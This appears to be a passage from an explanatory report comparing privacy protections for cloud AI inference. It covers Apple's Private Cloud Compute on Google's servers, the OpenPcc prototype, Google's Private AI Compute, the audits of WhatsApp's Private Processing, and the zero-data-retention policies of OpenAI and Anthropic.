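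PCC protects users from most of the people who work at Apple, and there is a good chance that a large, deliberate betrayal would leave evidence. Neither depends on trusting Apple's privacy policy, which is more than an ordinary cloud service can offer. At least on the original servers with Apple's chips, the chain still ends in Apple's own certificate, and a phone can't check it against anyone else's. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a version for Google's data centres that brings other companies' hardware into the chain.

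## Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, and OpenPcc: who vouches for the hardware

In the original Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple runs the service and issues the certificates that identify its servers as genuine. The version Apple announced in June 2026 runs on Google Cloud, with chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google, so other companies now supply part of the evidence. The same month, researchers released OpenPcc, a prototype that aims for similar protection on hardware anyone can buy. Both projects try to separate the operator from the root of trust. How much that helps depends on who checks the chipmakers' signatures and who has physical possession of the machines.

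### What Intel, Nvidia and Google each attest

Apple built its newest models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and work by agents that use tools, to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple also still runs PCC on its own chips, and the same five requirements apply to both.

Intel's processor uses Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to run the software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and signs a report of what software started in it.

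The model itself runs on an Nvidia Blackwell graphics processing unit (GPU), which attests that it is a genuine Nvidia chip and that nobody has tampered with it. Data travels to the GPU over an encrypted link. These protections do not justify Nvidia's claim to users that nobody, not even the system's builders, can look at their chats. The approved software has to read the prompt, and a genuine GPU works just as well for software that also saves a copy.

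Google's Titan chip covers the machine that contains the other two. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan sits between the memory holding a server's startup code and the components that run that code. The server checks the signature on every startup component, and a machine that fails this check cannot join Google's production systems. Titan also gives each machine a cryptographic identity and can block old firmware that Google has withdrawn.

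Titan matters because Apple does not rely on TDX alone to protect a virtual machine from the host, the software that manages the server's virtual machines. TDX is meant to work even if the host is hostile, but a host that cannot read a virtual machine's memory can still observe how it behaves, for instance how long its operations take, and can sometimes work out secrets from that. This is called a side-channel attack. Apple therefore also applies its rules on public inspection and staff access to the host software and firmware. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write for Google that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose. If it works as described, it answers much of ANSSI's complaint that cloud customers cannot audit everything that runs before their own software.

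Apple also prepares for a break-in after startup, which attestation would not reveal. A separate process is the first to read each request from the network. The shared model software restarts after a short time, and the server's attested keys sit in a second confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who took over the model software with a malicious request should therefore lose control at the next restart and be unable to steal the keys and impersonate the server.

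### Two roots of trust and a ledger of machines

Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent companies, for any component that an attacker could use to send out users' data. If Intel were the only root, an attacker who obtained a key for signing false Intel reports could pass off an ordinary computer as a PCC server. With a second root, the attacker would also have to defeat a chip with different keys and, ideally, different flaws.

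This works only if both roots attest to the same component. Suppose, for illustration, that each root has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. If an attacker has to defeat both, the chance that prompts are exposed is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if each root covers a different component, and a failure in either one exposes the prompts, the chance is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Adding a second manufacturer can therefore make a system much safer or somewhat less safe. Relying on Intel's and Nvidia's attestations alone would make it less safe, because each covers a different chip and readable prompts pass through both. Apple has not said which pairs of roots cover which components.

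The failures may not be independent either. Both chips are in Google's buildings, where the same technician could reach them. If one event had a 1% chance of defeating both roots, the overall chance of both failing would rise from 0.04% to about 1.04%.

An attestation shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not where that chip is. It could be in a server that the attacker bought second-hand. To address this, Apple keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. If verifiers accept only listed machines, a key from any other machine is useless, and adding a machine leaves a permanent entry.

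However, the ledger records which machines belong to the service, not their condition. If somebody tampers with a listed server, its entry stays the same. An outsider reading the ledger also cannot visit a machine to check that it matches its entry. The ledger therefore helps most against added or substituted machines.

Apple's announcement does not specify whether the phone itself checks the other companies' signatures, which matters more than any of these details. If it does, Apple alone can no longer make an ordinary computer look like a PCC server. If Apple's servers check the signatures and then issue an Apple certificate, the forgery described in the previous section is still possible. Apple says its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, which stops Google from substituting its own software but does not restrict Apple.

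Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale that Apple had devised for cloud AI security at a conference that month. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), level 0 relies mostly on company policy. Level 1 adds isolated, auditable servers, and level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting individual users. Level 3, the highest, where Apple places its own PCC, adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware.

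Not all of the protections were in place when the service started. Apple said in June that it would phase in the complete set during the summer preview, but did not say which ones were missing. It also promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. Live access would be an improvement because researchers cannot use the existing virtual research environment to examine the hardware in data centres. As of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have announced that the phase-in is complete or that the updated guide is out, though both may have happened quietly. Until Apple confirms that the phase-in is complete, it is safer to read the June list as a description of the design than of the servers now in use.

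### OpenPcc: one signed statement for two chips

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that runs Llama-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel server processor that supports TDX. A gateway passes encrypted requests to the server but cannot read them. Before sending a prompt, the user's client program attests the server much as in the hospital example, except that one signed statement covers both chips.

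1. The server collects one attestation report from the processor and another from the GPU. It sends both to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks attestations, together with its public key *K*.
2. Intel's service checks the reports, picks a nonce *n*, and computes a hash of the two values together, H(*n*, *K*). It returns one signed statement that covers both chips and contains this hash.
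3. The client checks Intel's signature. It then checks the contents, including whether debugging is off and whether the GPU's measurements match the expected ones.
4. The client computes H(*n*, *K*) from the nonce and the public key it has received. If a machine along the way had substituted its own key, the two hashes would differ.

The operator cannot produce such a statement without Intel, which answers the main objection to Apple's original design. But the assurance for both chips depends on a single Intel signature, so if someone stole the signing key, the GPU's report would add no protection. The two chips also cover different parts of the system, so neither chipmaker provides a backup for the other. Although its chipmakers are independent of the operator, OpenPcc therefore has the less safe arrangement from the invented figures above.

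The prototype's client also accepts a processor with the status "OutOfDate", even though rejecting old firmware is how a verifier excludes processors with known flaws. The paper's description of the client's checks includes the virtual machine's firmware measurement but not the measurements of its operating system or model software, while the security argument depends on the client checking all of them. These may just be shortcuts in a research prototype, but they would remain in any deployment that used the code unchanged.

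To keep its promise not to retain data, OpenPcc has to delete the KV cache as well as the prompt and the answer. This working memory stores intermediate results while a model generates an answer, and researchers had already reconstructed users' prompts from it. OpenPcc's design erases the cache before the answer leaves the server, but the paper also says that the next request overwrites the GPU's memory, which suggests some data may remain until then. OpenPcc leaves prompt injection out of scope and has no controls on which sources a model may read or where it may send data.

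### Rebuilding the program to check it

A reproducible build would let outsiders match OpenPcc's source code to the measurement that the client accepts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a process for parties that do not trust each other, in which one party compiles the program and publishes the binary, and the others compile it themselves, compare the results and discard their own copies. The build usually involves compiling the code, bundling it with the other files it needs, and packaging the bundle for the TEE. Every stage must give exactly the same result each time, because even a different timestamp in one file changes the hash. If the build cannot be made reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or the parties can use a program that an outside group has already checked.

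Reproducible builds do not protect against corrupted tools. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program with matching hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a 2016 conference talk that showed that tools for building TEE software were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

OpenPcc presents reproducibility as one of its main advantages, but the prototype is not yet reproducible because its server starts from a Debian Linux image that outsiders cannot rebuild to an identical measurement. The researchers leave a reproducible image to future work and say that nobody has solved the problem for a complete system at production scale. The prototype also lacks the planned public log of approved measurements. Outsiders can read OpenPcc's code, which is more than most companies allow, but they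 cannot yet match all of it to a running server.

### What the protection costs in speed

Getting a signed statement from Intel takes about two seconds, and the client's own checks take 1.53 milliseconds. The client can reuse the statement for several minutes, so if it covers *N* requests, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

2,032 / *N* + 1.53

This comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds for 1,000.

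The researchers also compared the whole system with the same service running without protection, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The median increase in the wait for the first piece of text was 6.7%, and after that the model generated text 3.8% more slowly. The wait increased by less than 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations. The largest increase was 28.9%, for a single very short prompt, because the fixed overhead made up more of the total.

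These results are encouraging for a small model, but the client ran on the same physical machine as the server, so the measurements leave out internet delays. The largest models also need many GPUs, while OpenPcc's signed statement covers only one processor and one GPU. The researchers have not yet worked out how to attest a group of machines serving one model.

### Seven properties, and some doubtful marks

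OpenPcc's researchers used public documents to grade their own system and six others on seven properties. The marks for OpenPcc and the three commercial designs follow.

| Property | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Anthropic's 2025 design | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model server can decrypt prompts | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Data does not outlast the request | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
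| Outsiders can rebuild the software | Partial | None | None | Full |
| Requests do not identify the user | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Users can attest the server | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Operator and root of trust are separate | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Runs on hardware that anyone can buy | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

OpenPcc's column describes the planned system. The prototype lacks a reproducible build and a relay to hide users' network addresses, and according to the paper, it will not provide anonymity until it has a relay. Apple's column describes the original servers with Apple chips, so its marks for separation and hardware do not apply to the version on Google Cloud.

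The paper's mark for Google's separation contradicts its text, which says that Google, like Apple, controls both the service and the hardware root of trust. Google's documents mostly support the text.

#### Who checks Google's servers

Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for AI features on Google's Pixel phones and other devices. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that ordinary processing runs in AMD's TEEs, which may be why the table gives Google full marks. But the models run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs itself, and attestation there starts from Google's Titan chip. Google describes the TPU platform as comparable to a typical TEE. Little is public about how it works, and *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports finding few details, even though its author had spent much of the year reverse-engineering Nvidia's equivalent.

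Google also checks AMD's attestations itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, describes the process. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses that key for a server only if the server has a pass from Borg Prime, which coordinates the work on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the pass after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google's assurance that AMD's signature was valid. If Google made Borg Prime issue a pass to a server that copied prompts, the phone would accept that server.

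This also means the table's full score for attestation is too high, because OpenPcc's own definition requires that users be able to check the server that processes their prompts.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has strongly protected users from malicious insiders, but that Google, "as a whole organization", could still decide to expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could build in a way to extract data. Users do have to trust some chipmaker, but the chipmaker does not also have to run the service, as Apple's use of Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres shows. Google has separated the roles elsewhere. Its Confidential Space product, in which business customers process sensitive data, can use Intel's service to check attestations. NCC Group (2025) found that this arrangement, with data stored on Amazon's cloud, removed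 the need to trust Google implicitly. That is a slight overstatement, since Google still has the machines.

Google's promise about who can receive data is more specific than the one in Apple's announcement. Google's rules block all outgoing data by default, including logs and crash reports, and list what may leave. NCC Group reviewed the configuration of those rules as part of 100 days of work, but the AMD platform was outside its scope. Other outside researchers had much less to examine, because in 2025 Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves. The researchers could see that the software had changed but not what it did.

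In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that would let an assistant continue a task on another device. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google will store this data encrypted, with the keys only on users' devices. Private AI Compute had previously erased everything at the end of a task. With the memory, Google would instead be promising that only the user can unlock the data it keeps. A server would still have to decrypt the memory while using it, so the user would also depend on attestation to protect the data during that step.

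Alongside the plan, Google published an updated technical brief, the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software. It says phones will be able to verify that software before sending data. This would bring the service closer to Apple's, although Google would still be vouching for its own TPUs. Google also now sells the TPU 8tx, a TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AMD makes the system's host processors. An outside company therefore provides a root of trust in the host processors, but not in the TPU itself.

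#### Anthropic's design

The table also wrongly gives Anthropic no mark for attestation. The text is again correct that all three commercial designs provide it, since the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a client that checks an attestation before it encrypts a prompt. But that paper sets out principles for building such a service and does not describe one in operation. The partial mark for encryption is fair, because the paper also allows a simpler version in which the cloud company decrypts prompts before they enter the TEE.

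Whether the design deserves full marks for separation depends on the cloud company. The design treats the model's owner and the cloud company as separate parties that do not trust each other, partly so that Anthropic could run a model on rented servers without the cloud company stealing it. If those servers use Intel's or AMD's TEEs, a third company vouches for the hardware. If they use Amazon's Nitro, which the paper gives as an example, Amazon both runs the servers and vouches for them, so only Anthropic would be separate from the root of trust.

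According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing this kind of service, which companies call private inference.

### When someone can touch the server

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys, which let them forge attestations. Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That is reasonable for a hospital that keeps its own server in a locked room, but much less helpful to someone whose main worry is the company housing the server.

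It also weakens OpenPcc's security argument. The researchers count the cloud company as a possible attacker with control of the physical hardware, but argue that it cannot forge an attestation because it cannot access the keys in the chips. The 2025 attacks showed that this is not always true. Because OpenPcc has no ledger of approved machines, its client cannot reject a forgery made with a key from somebody else's server.

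Apple's ledger is a good defence against that outsider if something the phone trusts checks it. A dishonest technician in a Google data centre is harder to stop. Google lists such people as a threat because they have legitimate reasons to open the machines. It uses metal detectors, removes debugging ports from its circuit boards and designs the boards to signal when someone disturbs a connector. With two roots of trust, the technician might also have to defeat two different chips in a listed machine. The technician also could not choose whose requests arrived there. These measures make a secret attack by one employee difficult, but a phone can't check the building's physical security, so users have to trust it or rely on an auditor who has visited.

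The measures do much less against Google acting as a company. Google makes the Titan chip, employs the guards and owns the buildings. The remaining protection comes from the Intel and Nvidia chips, which their makers do not claim can withstand an attacker with physical possession. Apple has neither Intel's keys nor free access to Google's servers. If phones check the signatures themselves, faking a PCC server on Google Cloud would probably take Google's cooperation, whereas Apple could fake one of the original servers alone. This is the main benefit of involving other companies, and it lasts only as long as they do not collude.

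Smaller providers are a harder case. OpenPcc sees it as an advantage that anyone with enough money could run such a service, but users would then have to trust the server rooms of companies they know little about. Miller describes a recent campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. As a result, OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, disconnected three of them, one of which apparently ran all its models in TEEs. Prompts can leak before they reach a TEE, so this does not establish that the TEEs failed, but it does show that using them was not enough to reassure OpenRouter.

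### Computing on encrypted data

Users would not need to trust the hardware to keep their prompts secret if the server never had to decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible in principle. The numbers from the blind signature example can illustrate it, with 33 and 3 still public, but this time the user has the secret number, 7.

- The user encrypts 3 and 5 by raising each to the power 3 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. This gives 27 and 26, which the user sends to the server.
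- The server multiplies them to get 702, which leaves a remainder of 9, and sends back the 9.
- The user raises 9 to the secret power 7. The remainder is 15, which is 3 × 5.

The server has multiplied two numbers without learning either of them. This works because *a*³ × *b*³ = (*a* × *b*)³. A language model also needs addition, and the encrypted version has to approximate any steps that are neither addition nor multiplication. Each operation takes far more computation on encrypted data than on unencrypted data.

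The OpenPcc paper cites THOR, a system that runs a language model under homomorphic encryption on GPUs and generates about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 128-token answer takes more than ten minutes. OpenPcc generates 88 tokens a second for a single user, so the same answer takes about a second and a half.

Multi-party computation instead divides the work among several companies so that none of them sees the data. To hide the number 12, a phone could send 70 to one company and −58 to another. Each company doubles its number, and the phone adds the results, 140 and −116, to get 24. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the companies have to exchange messages, and a model performs billions of multiplications for each token. The data stays secret only if the companies do not combine what they receive. SPRINT, a research system that adds random noise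 to this method, requires the operator to retrain the model slightly first. Anderson and colleagues call both methods impractical for AI today. They estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can now handle, such as producing a digital signature.

Even a fast version would mainly stop the operator from reading prompts. It would not hide who sent a request or when. The operator could also still run a cheaper model than the one it advertised, and detecting that would take a different technique, such as zero-knowledge proofs. An assistant also could not do all its work on encrypted text. Some program has to read the address to send the hospital's referral letter, and something still has to check that the clinic is on the agreed list.

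## WhatsApp's Private Processing: what outside auditors could check

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. An AI model that summarises a chat has to read it, and Meta runs its large models on servers. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an optional service that would summarise unread messages or suggest wording without giving Meta or anyone else access to the messages. The service would not retain access to them after the session. Any attempt to weaken the protection would either stop phones from sending data or become publicly discoverable.

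Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that Private Processing offers a different kind of guarantee from end-to-end encryption. Meta never has the key to ordinary messages, but Private Processing decrypts messages on a computer in Meta's own building, so users depend on the hardware and software to keep Meta from reading them.

When one member of a group asks for a summary, the phone also sends the other members' messages and display names, even if those members never chose to use the service. Meta points users to a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy for keeping a chat's messages out of AI features.

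Two security companies examined the system for Meta before its launch, with access to source code that the public cannot see. Their reports are among the most detailed public evidence about any private AI service.

### How the system differs from Apple's

Unlike Apple's devices, which decide in the background when to use Private Cloud Compute (PCC), WhatsApp sends messages to Private Processing only after the user taps a button. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in the source code of the iPhone and Android apps for their NCC Group report, *Security and Privacy Assessment*. The button also limits which data the model can reach, because the phone sends only the batch of messages the user wants summarised.

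The service runs on other companies' hardware, using confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips for the models. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, so the phone checks AMD's signature itself. Meta therefore cannot use its own certificate to vouch for a false server, whereas Apple could with its original servers.

The phone attests only the first server, which Meta calls the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator then attests two others, one that writes the summary and one that checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The phone relies on the Orchestrator's software to attest those two servers properly.

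Fastly runs the relay that hides users' network addresses, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, whereas Apple keeps its own log. The app refuses to connect to a server unless Cloudflare has signed its measurement, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help or a flaw in the check to run an unlogged version. However, Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta and none with WhatsApp's users. The main protection for users is the damage to the two companies' reputations if anyone caught them colluding.

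In 2025, the log was also weaker than the Merkle tree described earlier. Cloudflare published a series of signed, dated entries, but no hash connected each entry to the one before. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, their report for Trail of Bits, warned that Cloudflare could therefore rewrite an old entry and show different histories to different readers. The readers would have to compare every entry to notice. Their simplest remedy was to calculate each new log hash *D* from the previous one and the new entry *T*:

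*D*ₙ₊₁ = H(*D*ₙ, *T*ₙ₊₁)

Two readers with the same latest hash would then know they had the same history. Meta replied that cheating would require two companies, and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically. Bakos Lang and colleagues also objected to Meta calling the Cloudflare signature that the phone received an "inclusion proof", a term that normally implies a Merkle tree.

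Meta promised to publish its virtual machine images, as Apple does with its binaries, and the source code of some components. The app's source code is not public. The log contains hashes of the model weights and the standing instructions given to the models, but only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see the files themselves.

### Two reviews of the same system

| | Hess and colleagues, for Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues, for NCC Group |
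|---|---|---|
| Time | February 2025; fixes checked in April and May | First half of 2025, including checks of fixes |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on fixes | 115 person-days |
| Access | All source code, design documents and deployed servers | Mainly source code, with some tests on development systems |
| Findings | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
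| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed | 8 | 5 |

Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see user data while the servers were processing it, or that the servers kept it afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues reached similar conclusions. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed six of the eight high-severity problems and partly fixed the other two.

The two teams rated the same flaws differently, so a customer's idea of what was urgent would depend on which report they read. Both found that the app accepted a server firmware's self-reported security patch level without checking it against AMD's certificate. Hess and colleagues rated this high, and Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low. Both also found that approvals of old software never expired, which Hess and colleagues rated informational and Bakos Lang and colleagues rated medium.

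heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together and reports 49 vulnerabilities. The number of separate problems is smaller, since at least five appear in both lists. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much the teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total is

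*a* × *b* / *c*

With five shared findings, the formula gives 28 × 21 / 5, or about 118 flaws in total, of which the teams found 44. With ten shared findings, the total would be about 59, of which they found 39. The formula assumes that both teams had the same scope and that every flaw was equally easy to find, and neither is true here. The teams' scopes differed, which makes the estimate too high, but both were likely to find the obvious flaws, which makes it too low. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, and most of the missing flaws would probably be minor. Still, two lists this different are unlikely to include every flaw between them.

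### Valid attestations and broken promises

Several of the flaws would have let Meta's staff break a promise while users' phones saw nothing wrong.

One concerned a settings file. The server loaded it from its host, which Meta's engineers control, after the hardware had measured the software. An engineer could have used the file to make the server run extra code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have been valid because the measurement did not cover the file. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings from the file and checks their values. Selmanaj later found the same kind of flaw in Apple's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile.

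Another flaw was in how phones used the log. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including some for testing. The app checked that a server's measurement was in one of them, but not which one. An engineer could have registered a malicious version in a test log that nobody was watching. Phones would have accepted it, because attestation would have correctly identified the software and its measurement would have been in a public log. Meta changed the app to accept only specified logs.

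The third flaw could have exposed who was making a request. Each phone wraps its request in an outer layer of encryption that Meta's gateway removes. The phone got the gateway's public key from a Meta server that had identified the user. The gateway cannot tell users apart by their key if they all have the same one, but Meta could have given one person a different key and used it to identify that person's requests.

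The gateway still could not have read the messages, because the inner layer was encrypted for the attested server. But Meta could have sent that person's requests to a particular machine, such as one already compromised by an insider. The relay is supposed to prevent this targeting, but it would not have done so even while working normally. Both teams found the problem and rated its severity medium. Phones now get the key from Fastly, in a file signed by Meta, so Meta alone can no longer choose a key for each user. Hess and colleagues also found two similar weaknesses in the anonymous tokens that phones use to prove they are genuine WhatsApp clients, and Meta fixed those too.

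### What Meta left open

In one of the two partly fixed high-severity problems, the app accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was, including chips whose keys had leaked. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each of its chips' certificates in a Cloudflare log, somewhat like Apple's ledger of the machines at Google. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans a stronger check of each machine's identity. Hess and colleagues note that outsiders still cannot validate the integrity of the chips listed in the log.

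This also matters for the other review, in which Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on the hardware unlikely but assumed that Meta would verify that only its own chips were in use.

The other problem was the lack of reproducible builds. In the version Hess and colleagues first examined, a single engineer could have added malicious code that Meta's own security engineers would have been highly unlikely to discover. Meta has since automated the builds and started recording where each component comes from. These changes make it harder for one employee to deceive the company, but they do much less for outsiders, who still cannot reproduce the builds.

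Meta did not fix a low-severity finding that bears directly on the promise to keep nothing. When the service returned certain errors, the WhatsApp app could copy the server's reply, which Hess and colleagues warned might be sensitive, into diagnostic logs that authorised Meta engineers can read. Meta planned to keep such logs for 30 or 90 days, depending on the type. It replied that it continually invests in detecting accidental logging and relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible. These practices are reasonable, but Private Processing was meant to improve on this conventional kind of assurance. The "low" rating also seems lenient, since the flaw could let data from the protected server reach Meta's staff.

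Meta also left the length of the model's answers visible to anyone watching the encrypted traffic. If a model were trained to give unusually long answers about certain topics, an observer could infer that a chat had mentioned them. Meta agreed that this was possible but said the attack would be sophisticated and would reveal very little about unidentified users.

### What an audit adds to attestation

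An audit gives some evidence of what the attested software does. The auditors read code that Meta does not publish and tried to make it fail. In one test, Hess and colleagues altered one of the private files the server was supposed to check against the log. The server detected the mismatch, printed an error and started anyway. The auditors also found that the code did not yet verify the Nvidia chips' attestations, although Meta's design documents said that the system did. Meta fixed both problems.

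Bakos Lang and colleagues found a flaw that let the host add a network connection to the virtual machine, and messages might have left through it. Meta blocked this as well.

Audits can also cover the software on the phone, which server attestation leaves out. Meta, like Apple, writes the software that checks its own servers. Outsiders can examine the finished app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues say that verifying its behaviour this way would take significant work. Both audit teams read the app's source code instead.

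But a phone cannot check that the software now running is the software the auditors read. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they reviewed may differ from the code at launch. On 10 April 2025, they recorded that software approvals were valid for 90 days. By the time Hess and colleagues finished checking the fixes later that spring, the limit for virtual machine images was three weeks. The shorter limit was an improvement, but an equally quick change could have made the system less safe.

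Auditors could narrow this gap by publishing the measurement of the exact build they examined, so that researchers could find it in the log. Each later release would need its own review. Hess and colleagues recommended a similar step for when Meta could not promptly publish a new image. An independent reviewer would examine the changes and publicly report the result. They also urged Meta to commit to a maximum delay before publishing each image, as Apple has done with its 90-day limit.

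Meta paid for both reviews, which could have influenced what the auditors examined and how they described it. There is little sign that they softened their findings, given what Hess and colleagues wrote about the lone engineer. The limits on scope are a bigger concern. The review by Hess and colleagues excluded secret cooperation between Meta and Fastly or Cloudflare, as well as advanced physical attacks on the chips in Meta's data centres. These are some of the most plausible ways for Meta as a company, rather than one employee acting alone, to break its promises.

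Trail of Bits made its report public at Meta's request. An operator that received a much worse report might never make that request, so published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the industry. The public also cannot repeat the work. Hess and colleagues identify many of the fixes by change numbers from Meta's internal code system, which are meaningless without access to it.

### The service since the reviews

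In April 2026, Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can make private AI features possible, but only if developers get hundreds of details right. The October 2026 white paper describes a system with the same main suppliers, and some of the changes since 2025 strengthen it. Bakos Lang and colleagues had warned that a dishonest host could give a server the wrong date, making it accept software whose approval had expired. The servers now use an authenticated time source and a clock that the host cannot influence. The app also has the transparency reports Meta promised in 2025, which were meant to show users their requests, the data they shared and how the phone set up the secure session.

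Other changes go beyond what the 2025 reviews covered. Each model then ran on a single Nvidia chip. Meta now says some uses need several, and that data passes between H100 chips unencrypted. It argues that the connection's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting it reduce the risk. Bakos Lang and colleagues had said a version with several chips could be vulnerable to someone with physical access, though they thought such an attack improbable.

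The white paper also extends the term "messages" to calls and media. In 2025, the service handled only text, and the auditors warned that images could one day carry hidden instructions to the model. They did not consider such instructions a serious risk then, because the model had no access to sensitive functions and would at worst produce an incorrect summary. Private Processing can now search the web. Meta describes safeguards for this, but each search sends a query outside the protected servers after the model has read private messages. The promise about who receives users' data therefore now depends partly on what those queries contain, which neither team had reason to examine in 2025.

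## Zero data retention at OpenAI and Anthropic: promises to delete

Many businesses reach AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to a provider's servers and receive answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some of these customers zero data retention, a commitment not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. WhatsApp's app checks Meta's server before it sends a message, whereas a business with zero data retention signs an agreement and relies on the provider to carry it out.

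In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that some misuse of their most capable models can be detected only when software compares many requests, which requires storing them. Anthropic began keeping the data for 30 days. OpenAI then proposed leaving the records with the customer, and Anthropic announced a similar plan two weeks later.

### What "zero" leaves out

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible cyber attack". Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out of these logs, according to the company's guide to its API data controls. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that people using ChatGPT on a personal plan cannot get zero data retention.

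Approval does not cover every API endpoint (the address of a particular function), because some functions cannot work without storage. For example, OpenAI keeps an uploaded file until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set. Even the eligible endpoints store some data briefly. An answer that the model prepares in the background can stay on disk for about ten minutes. OpenAI may also keep an encrypted KV cache, the model's working memory, on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster. If a prompt makes the model call another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to whatever it receives.

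Anthropic's zero data retention has similar gaps. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists 29 days of storage for prompts submitted in batches and up to 30 days for data in the containers where the model runs code. The API generally rejects requests that use ineligible features under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, but customers cannot count on this under zero data retention. A programmer who adds an ineligible feature could therefore move patients' data outside the agreement without seeing an error message.

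Both companies also make exceptions for content their classifiers flag. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images and files customers submit and keeps any image flagged as possible abuse material for human review, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's exception is much broader. If its automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

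Under zero data retention, systems other than the model may also process the prompt. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that its staff cannot review customers' content, but its automated safety systems still examine every interaction. Many customers will find that acceptable, because automated review does not expose their content to a person who might recognise a name or repeat what they read. But OpenAI writes the software and can change it, so the promise about staff depends on the controls on what the software can save and send.

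### The 2025 order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a provider's promise to delete. In 2025, this happened to most users of ChatGPT.

OpenAI normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. The New York Times and other news organisations, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

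On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain the data it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the news organisations had identified. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not assume it was gone, even after the order ended.

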